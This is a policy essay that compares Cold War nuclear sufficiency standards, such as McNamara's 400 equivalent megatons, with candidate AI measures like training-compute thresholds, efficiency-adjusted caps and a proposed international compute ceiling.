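# How Much AI Is Enough? Candidate Measures of Sufficiency for Deterrence and Arms Control

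## What counted as enough nuclear weapons

In nuclear strategy, sufficiency is the idea that a state can have enough weapons that more would add little to its safety. In the 1960s, US Department of Defense analysts counted the warheads that would reach and explode over Soviet cities, adjusted for explosive power, and judged that about 400 would be enough. Nobody has agreed on a comparable measure for artificial intelligence, or on how much would be enough by any measure. The measure could be the computing power behind a system, the system's scores on tests, or the number of months by which one country leads another.

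AI planners lack a *sufficiency metric*, a measurable quantity with a stated value at which a state can say that it has enough, or that no one may have more. The American nuclear figure is the best-known attempt at one. Declassified memoranda show how officials arrived at that figure, and much of it was based on judgement.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response so damaging that attacking would not be worthwhile. Nuclear weapons complicate the threat because an attacker can first target the weapons that would be used to respond. An attacker that could destroy nearly all of them would have little reason to fear retaliation.

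In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, explained that strategists normally say a country has a first-strike capability only if it can eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, not merely if it can shoot first. Deterrence depends on a *second strike*, which is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike. The other side must also believe that these forces exist and that their owner would use them.

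The size of an arsenal is therefore a poor guide to its deterrent value. In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson dated 3 December 1964, McNamara listed four fractions that stand between the weapons a country owns and the weapons that reach their targets. Put together, they give:

delivered warheads = warheads in the force × alert rate × survival rate × reliability × penetration rate

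The alert rate is the share of the force ready to respond at once, and the survival rate is the share of those weapons that would still work after the enemy's attack. Reliability is the chance that a surviving weapon launches, flies and detonates as planned. Penetration is the chance that it gets past the enemy's defences. For example, a force of 1,000 warheads with hypothetical rates of 90, 80, 80 and 90 percent would deliver about 520.

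### Assured destruction

McNamara called the American standard *assured destruction*, the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on an attacker even after absorbing its first strike. It is a *deterrence floor*, the least capability a state needs to deter an attack or coercion. To turn this standard into a number of weapons, officials had to decide how much damage would deter the Soviet Union and then work out how many warheads would cause that damage.

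U.S. officials never had a firm answer to the question of how much destruction was enough, and their figures changed. In *Additional adjustments in the Minuteman program*, budget director Kermit Gordon (1963) gave McNamara's objective of that November as destroying 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population (68 million people) and half of industrial capacity, together with the government and its military controls. A year later, in a memorandum to Johnson, McNamara put the level at 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. He admitted there that the question "cannot be answered precisely" and offered the percentages as a reasonable assumption about what would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society.

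Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, gave a third version, 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry, in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* According to the summary of the book in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they called this level the secretary's judgement, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

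The figures also depended on how the Department of Defense measured industry. The department's next annual review, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), lowered the estimates of industrial damage at every level of attack, mainly because the department had redefined Soviet industrial capacity. The new index counted only gross industrial product, whereas the old one had given weight to war-support industries. The Soviet Union had concentrated those industries in a few places, so under the old index a few warheads seemed to destroy a great deal.

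The second question had a firmer answer because analysts could calculate it. The table gives some results from the 1964 memorandum. They assume one-megaton warheads (each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), a projected Soviet population of 240 million and little protection against fallout. The last column is calculated from the column of deaths.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
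|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 30,000 |

The row for 400 warheads is the first that meets both of the 1964 tests. Adding another 400 would have destroyed only three more percentage points of industry, because the first warheads fall on the largest cities and each later one on a smaller place. Beyond about 850, the targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Deaths level off less sharply than industrial damage does. Going from 400 warheads to 800 would have killed another 26 million people, which is a small return only if one has already judged that the first 68 million deaths are enough to deter.

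The number also included some margin. On the later estimates that Enthoven and Smith used, 200 delivered warheads would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry, enough to meet the lower end of their standard. McNamara still used 400 in his 1967 speech, saying that this many would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. He said American forces on alert then carried more than 2,200 weapons.

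Strategists state the 400 in *equivalent megatons* because warheads differ in size. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield, roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so a warhead of Y megatons counts as Y^(2/3) equivalent megatons. A 100-kiloton warhead has a tenth of the yield of a one-megaton warhead but counts as about 0.22 equivalent megatons, so about 1,860 of them would make up the 400.

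It was possible to calculate such a number only because cities stay where they are. Leitenberg (2026), in a paper that dates from the Soviet period, observes that the set of targets is more or less constant, so without active defences the result depends only on the attacker's arsenal. He contrasts this with *counterforce*, the targeting of an enemy's weapons, which is much harder to calculate because each side's forces affect what the other can do.

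### How far the number worked as a limit

McNamara added a rule that once the United States had assured destruction, any further offensive weapons had to be justified by their ability to limit damage to the United States if deterrence failed. Officials used this rule to argue for fewer missiles. Gordon wanted to slow the purchase of Minuteman, the main land-based missile, and relied on McNamara's own projections for 1969. Under expected conditions, the planned force would kill 158 million Soviet citizens with 950 Minuteman missiles and 165 million with 1,400. Without any Minuteman missiles, the submarines, bombers and other missiles would still kill 115 million, well above the objective. The *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara* noted that a similar analysis had found a cut of 200 Minuteman missiles acceptable.

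At least one official doubted that the analysis determined the size of the force. The official who forwarded the *Comment on DOD Memorandum*, a critique of the Pentagon's August 1963 plan for 1,200 Minuteman missiles, expected Enthoven to "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures." One colleague's suspicion isn't proof, but it fits the way the percentages drifted while the planned force changed much less.

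A more basic difficulty is that the standard set a level of damage but not the forces needed to cause it, which depended on what the Soviet Union did. In 1964 the Pentagon calculated that 540 Minuteman launchers could by themselves attack about 150 cities with a quarter of the Soviet population and two-thirds of its industry. If the Soviet Union put missile defences around 15 cities and aimed 300 of its own missiles at the Minuteman force, the same task would take 950 launchers. The Department of Defense review of 1965 estimated that being able to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads would cost $16.8 billion over ten years against a Soviet force that grew roughly as expected, and $28.5 billion against a much larger one with missile defences. A nationwide Soviet fallout shelter programme would also have lowered the 1964 estimate of deaths from 400 warheads from 28 to 21 percent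 of the population, below the 25 percent that McNamara had asked for.

In his 1966 memorandum *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, McNamara argued against a heavy missile defence for American cities because the Soviet Union had essentially the same need for an assured destruction force as the United States. If American defences threatened that force, Moscow would enlarge it, and the United States would be no better off than before. The assured destruction standard could therefore limit both arsenals only while neither government threatened the other's ability to retaliate. Strategists use the term mutual assured destruction for the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike.

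### The four criteria of 1969

President Richard Nixon's administration replaced McNamara's percentages with a looser formula. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013), traces the change to the approaching Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Soviet government would not negotiate on the basis of American superiority, while sceptics in Washington would attack any retreat from it. "Strategic sufficiency" was a phrase that might satisfy both. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), a top-secret decision memorandum of 24 June, defined it for planning purposes by four requirements:

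1. High confidence that the American second strike would deter an all-out surprise attack on US strategic forces.
2. Forces that leave the Soviet Union with no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
3. The ability to prevent the Soviet Union from causing significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than it would itself suffer.
4. Defences that keep the damage from small attacks or accidental launches low.

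The first of these is close to assured destruction without the numbers. The third is a different kind of standard because it compares the damage each side could do to the other. Suppose that each side can kill 30 percent of the other's population, and the Soviet Union then builds enough to kill 45 percent. The American ability to retaliate has not changed, so the United States would still have enough by McNamara's test, but under the third criterion it would have to add weapons or defences. The third criterion also does not set a level of armament. Two countries can satisfy it with a few hundred warheads each or with ten thousand each, as long as the damage stays roughly even.

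Pentagon estimates from 1964 show how the two tests could give different results. By those estimates, 100 ten-megaton Soviet warheads would kill 88 million people in the United States, while 400 American warheads would kill 68 million in the Soviet Union, because Americans were more concentrated in large cities and Soviet warheads were bigger. An American force that could deliver 400 warheads would therefore pass the assured destruction test but fail the comparison, at least on deaths. It would need to deliver nearly twice that many to kill as many people as the Soviet warheads would.

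Officials had doubts about the new formula from the start. Within weeks the National Security Council commissioned a study, *U.S. Strategic Capabilities* (1969), whose questions included what changes to the criteria the council should consider. Asked what sufficiency meant, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said it was "a good word to use in a speech" and, with an oath, that it meant nothing more. Krepon adds that the standard did not block new weapons programmes. Comparisons of the two arsenals later replaced absolute standards. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes American intelligence estimates that Moscow rejected sufficiency altogether.

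### The AI terms, and where the two countries stand

In AI, *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest measure to a count of warheads. Engineers express it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Compute measures an input, whereas a *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do and scores it against a set of tasks, human performance or a stated level of danger.

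Much of the strategic worry about AI concerns systems that do not yet exist. *Superintelligence* means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems developing better successors, which then develop better ones. If that process ran quickly, a country that was slightly ahead initially might end up far ahead. Nuclear planners did not face this problem because warheads do not develop their own successors.

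As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are all American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the leading American models. The leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading laboratories, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research.

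## What a measure of enough AI would have to do

Whether a state has enough of a weapon depends on what the weapon is for. Preble and Ruiz, in *In a Nuclear World, Arms Control Is the Only True Deterrent*, argue that nobody can calculate a sufficient number in the abstract, because an arsenal that is too large for one purpose may be too small for another. The same applies to AI, where "enough" can mean any of three things:

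- a *deterrence floor*, the minimum for deterrence
- an *agreed ceiling*, the most capability that the parties to an agreement may have
- an *intervention threshold*, the level of a rival's capability at which a state would act to stop it

A government applies a floor to its own forces and a threshold to its rival's, while a ceiling binds everyone who signs.

### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

Floors and ceilings address different concerns. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Toward Accountable Nuclear Deterrents* (2020), George Perkovich contrasted the usual question of how much is enough to deter an adversary with the question of how much is too much. In his view, an arsenal was too much if it was too likely to cause a humanitarian and environmental catastrophe that no government could justify.

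A number can work as a ceiling for arms control without being an adequate floor for deterrence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Both governments had accepted the number and the rules for counting towards it. But in the first of the two papers in Weaver and Woolf's *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control* (2024), Weaver concludes that the United States would need more than 1,550 to deter Russia and China at the same time. The Arms Control Association's *Does the United States Need More Nuclear Weapons?* argues that more warheads would not improve deterrence. The two disagree about how many warheads deterrence requires, and neither argument depends on whether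 the warheads can be counted.

By contrast, the 1960s measure of 400 delivered warheads gave American planners a minimum but could not have served as a treaty limit, because inspectors cannot count delivered warheads in peacetime.

Uranium enrichment provides an intervention threshold. Nuclear power stations do not need bomb-grade uranium, so a country that starts producing it gives its neighbours good reason for alarm (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The same level of enrichment would make a poor deterrence floor, because uranium at a known plant is not yet a weapon and an enemy could bomb the plant.

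AI has no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states could define reliable signs that a rival was close to a decisive AI system. She adds that anyone setting a threshold must assume that there is a clear difference between having such a system and not having it, and that the rival's armed forces would use it as soon as it existed. She thinks it more realistic to deter particular uses of AI than its development. Announcing a threshold also has a drawback. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that an explicit red line lets an opponent safely come right up to it, whereas a vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away.

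### The premises behind sufficiency

An argument that a state can stop at a stated value needs some or all of these premises:

1. **Levelling off.** Beyond some point, more capability brings little further benefit.
2. **No cancelling.** A rival cannot take the benefit away by building more of its own.
3. **Observability.** Both sides can see how much of the quantity each of them has.
4. **Stable meaning.** A given value has the same strategic significance in later years as it has today.
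5. **Resistance to gaming.** A state cannot easily satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose.

Arms control limits can be gamed. The 1972 SALT agreement capped missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and the United States and the Soviet Union both enlarged their arsenals by putting several warheads on one missile.

AI capability is hard to observe. Nishank Motwani, in The National Interest's *How AI Will Impact Deterrence*, points out that governments cannot measure it the way they count tanks, missiles or submarines. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies an explanation by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman of why arms control is so rare. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is used throughout the economy. Both conditions apply to general-purpose AI.

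Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. International inspectors could visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's conventional forces. But to verify a limit on AI models, they would probably have to see the algorithms, the training data and the plans for using the models.

A quantity that governments can observe is not a sufficiency metric until someone specifies how much of it is enough. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), proposes that governments track National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. It also proposes Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a decision to use computing power for national purposes and its availability. Both would help compare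 countries, but the paper does not specify how much of either would be enough.

The three roles do not need the same premises:

| Premise | Deterrence floor | Agreed ceiling | Intervention threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| No cancelling | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Observability | The rival must believe the capability exists | Every party must be able to check | The intervening state must see it in time |
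| Stable meaning | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Resistance to gaming | Matters mainly if a state bluffs | Needed | Needed |

A floor depends mostly on the first two premises. The rival has to believe the deterrent would work but does not need an exact count of it. The owner has to judge what the rival fears, as McNamara did when he chose his percentages. In a paper published by Brookings (2012), Keith Payne criticised the assured destruction method for answering "how much is enough?" with only "apparent mathematical precision".

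An agreed ceiling can be useful even if neither of those premises holds. When each side's gains cancel the other's, both would save money by stopping at the same level. But each would also gain more by cheating, so the agreement would need closer inspection. The ceiling must also be no lower than any party's floor, which is the problem Weaver sees with a limit of 1,550 warheads.

An intervention threshold makes sense only if the benefit of more AI has not levelled off, since a state is unlikely to risk war to deny its rival a trivial gain. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. If capability improves gradually as resources grow, the country behind loses by attacking and can wait. If capability improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, the country behind has a stronger reason to attack first. Only the abrupt case offers a useful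 threshold, and the country behind would have to recognise it before its rival reached it.

### When more stops helping

A small model shows how much depends on levelling off and no cancelling. Suppose that the benefit a state gets from n weapons is

1 − e^(−n/k)

where k determines how quickly the benefit levels off. With k = 100, the first 100 weapons give 63 percent of the possible benefit, 200 give 86 percent and 400 give 98 percent. Another 400 add less than two percentage points. The damage to Soviet industry in the 1964 estimates flattened out in a broadly similar way.

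Now suppose that the benefit is the chance of winning a contest against a rival. Economists who study conflict most often write this chance as

a^m / (a^m + b^m)

where a and b are the two sides' forces and m determines how much superiority counts. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe a low m as a noisy conflict. As m approaches zero the outcome becomes a lottery, and as m grows very large the stronger side always wins. With m = 2, a side with twice its rival's forces wins 80 percent of the time, because 2² / (2² + 1²) = 4/5. With m = 1 the figure is 67 percent. If both sides double their forces, every term in the fraction grows by the same factor and the odds stay where they were.

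| Own force | Rival's force | Saturating benefit (k = 100) | Chance of winning (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 98% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | almost 100% | 80% |
| 800 | 800 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | almost 100% | 50% |

In the saturating case, a state with 400 weapons can ignore what its rival builds, but in the contest it cannot safely stop at any number, because the rival can always build enough to win.

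Costs would eventually limit spending in both cases, but in different ways. If each weapon costs 1 and the full benefit is worth V, the best number to buy in the saturating case is k × ln(V/k), whatever the rival does. With k = 100 and V = 5,000, that is 391 weapons, and doubling V raises it only to 461. Officials who disagreed widely about the value of deterrence would therefore choose forces of similar size. In the contest with m = 2, two equal rivals each spend V/2, so doubling the prize doubles both forces. Since each has an even chance of winning, neither gains anything on average. The argument for a ceiling is that both would be better off if they could agree to halve their forces.

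The contest also makes it hard for two rivals to stay disarmed. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that under the ratio formula, when neither side has any forces, the smallest investment raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. He proposed a formula that uses the difference between the two forces instead, so that a tiny force brings only a tiny advantage. In one of his examples, the first unit of effort returns no more than the resources it uses, and both sides can remain at zero. Hirshleifer thought the ratio suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference suited wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. Economists have few estimates of which formula fits real wars, and there is even less evidence for AI rivalry.

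Nuclear weapons can fit either the saturating case or the contest, depending on their targets. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which willingness to run risks matters more. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Preble and Ruiz would size the American arsenal to seriously harm the ten largest population centres of each nuclear-armed state. That requirement would not grow if a rival added missiles or hardened its silos.

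Other strategists want to threaten a rival's forces and protected sites, so their requirements rise as the rival builds more of them. Payne and Schneider (2025) argue in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options* that the current American force probably cannot cover all the new Chinese targets, partly because China is building underground facilities.

### Does the benefit of AI level off?

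AI may not have a single benefit that levels off. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a missile, a submarine or a tank. Armed forces can use it to operate uncrewed vehicles, interpret images and help commanders manage a battle. When one use reaches its limit, the others may still be improving, so on this view there may be no single amount of AI that is enough for deterrence.

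Horowitz was writing about narrow systems that each did one task. The leading models now do many, which makes the comparison with electricity closer. Pruet and colleagues observe that gains in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, so the first group to reach one important capability level may be the first to reach several. Such linked gains would also make it hard for a treaty to cap one dangerous ability without limiting others.

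AI also has more economic value than nuclear weapons ever did. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this one of its main contrasts with earlier arms control, describing the value of nuclear weapons as purely military, whereas the military and economic rewards of AI reinforce each other. A government with enough AI for its armed forces would still want more for its industries, and its armed forces could then use what those industries developed. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conclude that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for each sector.

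These arguments count heavily against a single number for AI as a whole. They are weaker against a number for one military task, because many tasks limit how much a better system can add. Suppose an AI system searches drone footage showing 1,000 vehicles. If its detection rate rises from 90 to 99 percent, it finds another 90 vehicles, but a further rise to 99.9 percent adds only nine more.

Better models may also stop helping an army when something else limits its performance. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, similarly told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. If they are right,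 a rival can still gain an advantage through deployment after the benefit of better models levels off.

A good-enough level is most likely to last when an opponent cannot make the task harder. An enemy can hide its vehicles among decoys, and Lonergan cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that AI may make military deception more effective. An opponent can also make planning harder. Pruet and colleagues describe plans that contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. If the harm appears after 12 steps, a system that looks 12 steps ahead can avoid it, and one that looks 20 steps ahead does no better. But an opponent that can look 20 steps ahead can set a trap that takes 15, so looking 12 steps ahead is no longer enough.

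Some tasks stay easy no matter how good the opponent's AI becomes. Fearon gives the example of a general who privately tosses a coin to choose between lines of attack. The enemy cannot predict the choice before the order goes out, because more computing power would not give it the information it lacks. A deterrence floor for AI is most plausible for tasks like this, where the rival gains nothing by building more AI.

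## Training compute as the measure

Training compute is the easiest of the candidate measures to write into a treaty. It is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts, and it depends on chips that are expensive, specialised and hard to hide in large quantities. Its main weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

### Counting the operations

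A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the compute as:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

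DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An inspector who couldn't see the model could estimate the same total by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would reach DeepSeek-V3's total in about four days. A false declaration is harder to sustain when inspectors can estimate the total in two ways.

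Developers choose a model's size and the amount of data in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a training run will use, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that a large training run is a fairly visible industrial event. It needs chips, electricity and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished.

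According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs probably now exceed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

### Thresholds in current law

Legislators already use training compute to decide which developers must follow special rules.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
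| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

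These thresholds trigger duties for companies, mostly to report and manage risk. They are not limits agreed between states. None of the three laws caps the size of a training run, and the EU law does not cover AI for purely military purposes.

A reporting rule can still work if its threshold is slightly wrong. If the threshold is too low, some companies file unnecessary reports, and if it is too high, regulators miss a model that they may hear about anyway. But if rival governments agree to a limit and set the threshold too high, one of them could build the system that the other signed the agreement to prevent.

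### A proposed ceiling between states

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted an agreement with such a limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The draft contains these limits:

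- It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs need neither.
- Further training of models that already exist may use no more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limits on chips and training complement each other. Sixteen H100s at half their maximum speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24.

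This cap is far below the amount of compute companies already use to train models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the largest training runs today use at least 100 times the cap. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones with that much compute.

To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory to declared data centres. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Each training run in the middle band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

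Scher and colleagues concede that under their proposed agreement the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They add that inspections might expose sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers, although they argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

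McNamara's analysts could look up the expected effect of 400 warheads in a table of damage estimates, but no such table supports the figure of 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose it as a precaution because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities. That is a reasonable way to set a safety margin, but a government can't use it to judge whether 10^25 would still be safe or 10^23 would be unnecessarily strict. The figure also can't serve as a deterrence floor, because nothing connects an amount of compute with what a rival would fear.

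### What a fixed cap permits

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Effective compute* adjusts for these gains:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

Suppose that training becomes three times as efficient each year. After three years, a training run at a fixed compute cap would achieve what took 27 times as much compute at the start. Two governments could obey the cap throughout and still end up with models that it was supposed to prevent.

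Scher and colleagues use this threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the analysis found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Anson Ho, the lead researcher on that analysis, has since suggested a much higher rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate includes *post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after its initial training on general text.

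The table shows how each rate would affect a fixed cap. The last column gives the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that uses 10^26 FLOP today.

| Annual efficiency gain | Source | Effective compute after three years | Time to match a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 8× | 6.6 years |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 27× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1,000× | 2 years |
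| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 125,000× | 1.2 years |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Some estimates also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods. The width of the range matters more to a negotiator than the best guess, because a cap that might permit anywhere from 8 to 125,000 times the effective compute after three years does not set a stable limit.

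Estimates of the catch-up rate can be higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability level. The estimate relies on subjective weights for the different levels, and it comes from the institute that drafted the agreement. Even so, the catch-up rate is the relevant one for a compute ceiling, because the ceiling fails as soon as somebody can reproduce a dangerous model with less compute than it allows.

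A cap might hold better than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If larger runs follow the same pattern, a cap on compute would also limit how much developers gained from new methods. However, the experiments only went up to about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and they did not measure gains from better data, which Ho suspects accounts for most of the progress.

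In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best test scores models could achieve with a given amount of initial training compute, then compared those estimates with later models' scores. The estimates still fit closely on four of six tests, but in mathematical reasoning the scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. This unevenness is hard to reconcile with a uniform tenfold gain every year. It suggests that a compute cap might work for some abilities but fail for others, so no single correction would suit them all.

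Rivals under the same cap on training compute could still be unequal. If two countries each train with 10^24 FLOP and one has methods that are three times as efficient, it has three times the effective compute. A cap would therefore shift their competition from buying chips to improving methods. Inspectors can count chips but can barely observe methods, so each government could suspect the other of pulling ahead without breaking any rule.

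### Falling caps and limits on research

Negotiators could lower the cap each year to offset the gains. If the initial cap is C and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years would have to be:

C / g^t

With a threefold annual gain, a cap of 10^24 would fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. With a tenfold gain, it would fall to 10^21, a tenth of the level at which the draft agreement starts to require approval.

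The parties would have to agree on g in advance, and an error would compound each year. If they assumed a threefold annual gain and the true figure was tenfold, the effective cap would rise 37-fold in three years. If the true figure was twofold, the effective cap would fall by 70 percent over the same period, and both parties would give up more than they intended.

The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. If it fell threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would drop below one H100 within three years; if it fell tenfold, this would take about 15 months. Inspectors would then be searching for individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable even if it were possible.

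Control over the revisions is another difficulty. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would each have a veto, so a country that benefited from the drift could block the correction.

For these reasons Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself. Their draft covers work that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, allows training across scattered sites, or leads to better AI chips. It would still allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that a cap on compute alone would not limit the other source of progress.

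Sudden advances strengthen that argument. By one estimate, the *transformer*, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A timetable of annual reductions could not account for a jump like that.

Research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine permitted medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research.

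In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) agrees that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some research limits, but points out that governments may refuse to open classified programmes. Rules aimed at human researchers will also achieve less as AI systems take over more of the work, which is already happening at the leading laboratories.

### Capability that training compute misses

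A developer can improve a model's answers without increasing its training compute by letting it reason for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for DeepSeek-V3. A model that writes ten times as many tokens before answering uses roughly ten times as much compute for that answer, but a treaty based on training compute would not cover the increase.

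Developers can partly trade training compute for compute used to run the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce the compute needed for each run by about a factor of ten. By the same estimate, a country with a tenth of the training compute it wanted might make up the difference by using three to ten times as much compute to run the model. However, Barnett notes that very long reasoning may itself require a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

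Reinforcement learning also weakens training compute as a measure. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A regulator who ranked models by compute would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 is generally more capable.
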